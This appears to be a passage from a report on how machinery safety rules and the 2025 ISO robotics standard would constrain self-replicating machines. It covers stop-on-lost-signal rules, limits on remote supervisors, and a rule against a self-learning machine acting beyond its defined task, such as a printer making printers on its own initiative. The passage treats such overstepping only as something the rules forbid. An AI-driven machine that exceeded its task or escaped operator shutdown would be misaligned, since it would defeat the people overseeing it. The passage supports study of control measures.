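| Lost signal | A remote-controlled mobile machine must stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time |
| Supervision | An autonomous mobile machine with a supervisory function must not operate while that function is inactive |
| Attack | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference, where the risks call for it |
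| Updates | Machines must record changes to their software, and the log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload |
| Autonomy | A self-learning control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space |

The rules on signals and supervision resemble the Guidelines' idea of broadcast dependence. A building robot that followed these rules would stop soon after its operators cut the link, even if it carried a complete plan. A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, so an intruder who took over only that role could not give the robot a new design to build.

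The rule on defined tasks would forbid a printer from making printers on its own initiative. It would still allow the spares requested by the manager who asked for one for every machine, because making them would then be the task. None of these requirements limits how many machines a machine may make. They also apply to manufacturers, and a captor who builds new machines without the stop function is unlikely to seek approval.

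The main international standard for factory robots changed in February 2025. The new version, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops. It also adds requirements for cybersecurity, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". None of its clause headings mentions robots that make other robots.

The ISO standard covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. A fenced building site might qualify, but a residential street would not. The standard also excludes military robots, space robots and service robots that the public can approach. It therefore doesn't cover some of the most likely places for a deliberate self-replicator, such as the Moon or a military base.

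In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines, and their release into nature, needed standards or guidelines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law omitted that wording and called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices.
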